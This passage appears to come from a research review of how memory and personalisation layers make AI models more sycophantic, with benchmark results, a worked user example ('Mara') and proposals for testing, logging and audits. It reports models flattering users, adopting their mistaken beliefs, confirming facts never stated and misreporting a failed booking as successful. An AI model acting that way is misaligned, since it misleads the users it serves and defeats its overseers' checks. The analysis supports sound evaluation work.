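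Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after the harmful training, and when 2 per cent of users were susceptible, they found no difference from the original model. Language models that read conversations like those used in training could recognise the more obvious harms but sometimes missed the subtler ones. Only the developer has those conversations, so an outside tester can't easily repeat the check.

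### Agreement on facts, flattery and style

Suppose Mara believes that revenue rose by 12 per cent, but the report gives 2 per cent. A summary that repeats her figure agrees with her but is factually wrong. A summary that calls her expansion plan excellent, despite the report's warnings, flatters her. A three-line summary only matches the length she prefers. A tester can check the revenue figure against the report, but to recognise flattery, the tester has to judge what a fair reader would have said about the plan.

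Following a user's style preferences can also lead an agent to omit important content. If, to keep a summary to three lines, the agent leaves out a warning that would change Mara's decision, the summary misleads her even though it has the format she asked for. The agent should shorten everything else before cutting such a warning.

### Does memory make models more agreeable?

The best evidence from real people concerns flattery. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of everyday conversations between 38 students and GPT 4.1 Mini, averaging 90 queries per student. They asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, adapted from posts on a Reddit forum whose members had decided that the writer was in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the writer had done anything wrong. GPT-4o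 judged the answers and agreed with the majority of human annotators 81.5 per cent of the time.

The models answered with no context, with a student's conversations in the prompt, or with a short memory profile drawn from those conversations. The last two columns give the estimated change in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic answers with no context | With the student's conversations | With a memory profile |
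|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

In three models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the conversations it was based on. But the prompt with the profile also told the model to personalise its answer, which may account for part of the increase. Some of the effect of long context isn't personal, since conversations unrelated to the student raised the rate by 5 points in GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 in Gemini and 15 in Llama. The result for GPT 5.1 suggests that a model can use memory without becoming more flattering, at least on this test.

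Jain and colleagues also had the students rate explanations of political topics by two of the models. On average, adding the students' conversations didn't bring the explanations significantly closer to the students' views. When the model had inferred those views correctly, however, adding the conversations brought the explanations closer by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. Such an explanation may show the student only one side, even if it contains no false statements or praise.

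### What the notes leave out

Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, tested whether models agree with a user's mistaken beliefs on scientific, medical and moral questions. The user expressed each belief in a synthetic conversation. Models then answered a related question, with either the whole conversation in the prompt or notes that a commercial memory product had extracted from it. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 switched to the answer that fitted the user's mistake, among questions it had answered correctly with no context.

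| Questions | Whole conversation | Mem0 | MemOS | Zep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science and medicine | 1.1% | 3.5% | 2.6% | 3.7% |
| Moral choices | 5.7% | 41.2% | 34.3% | 18.1% |

The notes had a large effect on moral choices but only a small effect on answers about science and medicine. A model may reasonably take some account of the user's values when making moral choices, but these questions came from a collection that excluded controversial norms, so most people would agree on the answers.

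Bensal and colleagues attribute much of the problem to omissions from the notes. If Mara says something mistaken and the assistant corrects her, the memory product may store her claim without the correction. In conversations where the assistant had challenged the user, Mem0's rate on moral choices was 42.1 per cent if the user held firm. It was only 6.9 per cent if the user admitted the mistake, because the notes then recorded the change of mind.

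They tried three remedies on Mem0, whose rate at the start of this test was 41.0 per cent. A warning in the prompt that memories might contain misconceptions reduced it to 26.5 per cent. Including the assistant's messages when extracting notes reduced it to 20.3 per cent, though the notes sometimes attributed the assistant's correction to the user. Replacing the notes with a summary of both sides of the conversation reduced it to 12.8 per cent. The last two remedies also slightly improved scores on a separate memory test, while the warning slightly lowered them. The summaries could not reconcile old information with new, so they would probably get worse over a long history.

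The effect on factual accuracy can be larger in tests designed to expose it. *MemSyco-Bench* uses simulated histories in which a user's belief or preference points to the wrong answer. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 74.3 per cent of factual questions correctly without memory, and between 56.3 and 63.4 per cent with memory, depending on which of seven memory systems it used. Telling the model to use memory only when appropriate helped when memory conflicted with evidence, but consistently harmed performance on tasks where the user's preferences should have shaped the answer. Asking the model "Are you sure?" generally made the results worse.

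In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) report a median failure rate of 97 per cent across 18 models when stored beliefs could bias an answer. They built the test by searching for combinations of memories and questions that caused failures, so the figure is a poor guide to how often such failures occur in ordinary use.

### Personal details where they don't belong

An assistant can also misuse accurate notes about a user without agreeing to anything false. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) has 1,700 questions for 20 user profiles, based on an existing set of long dialogues, and tests for irrelevant personal references, sycophancy and repetitive answers. In one example, a user who often talks about cooking asks how HTTP differs from HTTPS, and a good answer doesn't mention cooking.

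On questions unrelated to the user's interests, GPT-4o-mini scored 99.9 out of 100 without memory, 77.6 with plain retrieval and 38.0 with MemU, a more elaborate memory system. Across all the models and memory methods, overall scores were 26.2 to 61.1 per cent lower than without memory. A model without memory has no notes to misuse, so its near-perfect score on unrelated questions is automatic, and developers can learn more by comparing the memory systems with each other.

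This happened partly because the memory systems retrieved notes even when no relevant ones existed. The models also gave the notes more than twice as much attention as the question, after adjusting for length. Attention measures how strongly a model draws on each part of its prompt, but high attention doesn't prove that the notes changed the answer.

OP-Bench also tested whether models would confirm things the user had never told them. GPT-4o-mini scored 68.5 for resisting such false memories without notes, but only 22 to 27 with notes. Deng's retrieval system denied almost all absent facts, but its prompt specified when to do so. Storing memory as text therefore doesn't prevent false confirmations unless the model also has a way to handle facts missing from that text.

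The repetition score needs more careful interpretation because it falls when a model's answers to related questions resemble one another. Mara wants three plain lines every time, which could make the answers she gets more alike, and some of that similarity might lower the score even though she asked for it.

Prompts and filters that made models more selective improved OP-Bench scores by up to 20 per cent, but some lowered performance on a separate memory test by up to 8.5 per cent. *PersistBench* similarly found that GPT-5.2 had the lowest failure rates on irrelevant and biasing memories, but Claude Opus 4.5 was best at using helpful ones.

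### What a fixed base model guarantees

Keeping the base model fixed protects its training from any user's feedback, but the personalised system may still behave differently from the model the developer tested. In all the memory experiments above, the notes changed the answers even though the weights stayed the same.

User vectors can have the same effect. Suppose a model flatters the user in 5 per cent of its answers, and a system like PReF generates 16 candidates and picks the one that best fits the user. If the candidates are independent, the chance that at least one is flattering is 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or about 56 per cent. If the user's past choices have taught the system to prefer flattery, it would then flatter that user in most of its answers.

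Even harmless notes can affect safety. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) found that ordinary personal memories made agents more likely to go along with harmful requests, at rates 15.8 to 243.7 per cent higher than those of agents without memory. The absolute rate can still be low after a large relative increase, but testing only agents without memory would have missed the change.

Testing only the base model covers just the empty user state. Testing a sample of real or realistic states is better but can still miss a small group. If 2 per cent of users have a state that causes trouble, a random sample of 100 users will include none of them about 13 per cent of the time. If only one user in a thousand has such a state, a developer would need to sample about 3,000 users for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one.

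How thoroughly a developer can test personalisation depends on the kind of layer. A developer could test all 180 combinations of instructions in FABLE's full catalogue, but not every possible free-text note. With weight updates, the developer also has to retest the model itself, because each update can change its answers even when the prompt contains nothing about the user.

Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that SDPO's training signal "does not by itself distinguish between benign and adversarial learning signals". A user could deliberately steer a continually personalised model towards unsafe behaviour. They suggest adding principles for handling feedback to the prompt used to interpret the user's reply, but they didn't test this. A user could also steer the model badly without meaning any harm. The susceptible users in Williams and colleagues' experiment played people who sincerely liked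 the answers they got.

External layers have the same weakness. PAHF can save a bad instruction as readily as a good one, and FABLE can't distinguish high scores for good advice from high scores for flattery.

### Resetting, logging and fixed limits

Keeping personalisation in a layer separate from the model's weights makes mistakes easier to find and undo. Clearing a user's notes and vectors returns the agent to the base model that the developer tested, without needing a saved copy of earlier weights.

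If the software logs which notes and vectors it used, a developer can rerun a request without them to see whether they changed the answer. Jain and colleagues suggest a similar comparison for detecting sycophancy automatically. Mara's summary should be shorter with her notes than without them, but the revenue figure should be the same. A developer could rerun only a sample of requests to limit the extra computation. A developer can make the same comparison by detaching an adapter, but that can't show which piece of feedback caused the difference.

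The comparison is reliable only if the answer without notes is sound. GPT 4.1 Mini gave sycophantic advice 73 per cent of the time with no context, so a developer using that model would also need an independent standard.

Fixed limits on actions, such as FABLE's list of permitted actions, can't block flattery, because no single command produces it. Limits on what the system stores may help more. A note could record Mara's belief that revenue rose by 12 per cent alongside the report's figure of 2 per cent, instead of her belief alone. Bensal and colleagues' results support storing the correction with the claim.

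### Standards for every user

The support conversations show a problem with Gârbacea's proposal to sort behaviour by whom it affects. When a model encourages a harmful habit, the person harmed is often the user who approved of the answer. Gârbacea's separate rule that safety-critical information stays the same for everyone works better in such cases.

The booking experiment also suggests that an agent should report its own actions truthfully to every user. Mara may want a one-word confirmation and Tom a full record, but neither should be told that a failed booking succeeded.

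Even if every user gets a different system, auditors can test all of them against common standards. For example, an auditor could ask the same factual question with many different user states loaded and check that only the style of the answer changes. This partly answers the objection that personalisation leaves nobody able to hold the developer to account.

Explanations of political and other value-laden topics are harder, because there may be no single right answer to compare against. Gârbacea wants systems to be transparent, give users control and keep showing them other views. Gârbacea proposes choosing those views through open deliberation, with a right to challenge the result.

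Gârbacea also wants users to be able to inspect, correct, delete and reset what a system has learnt about them, and to set preferences that override its inferences. These controls would help with Mara's complaint about length, because she can see the fault and wants it fixed. Someone who enjoys being flattered has little reason to use them, which is why Gârbacea's proposal for independent audits matters. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) offers a possible model for such audits. Its experiments, with people in the United States, Britain and India, covered public policy, finance and health. They measured how often a model used manipulative tactics and whether people's beliefs and decisions changed.
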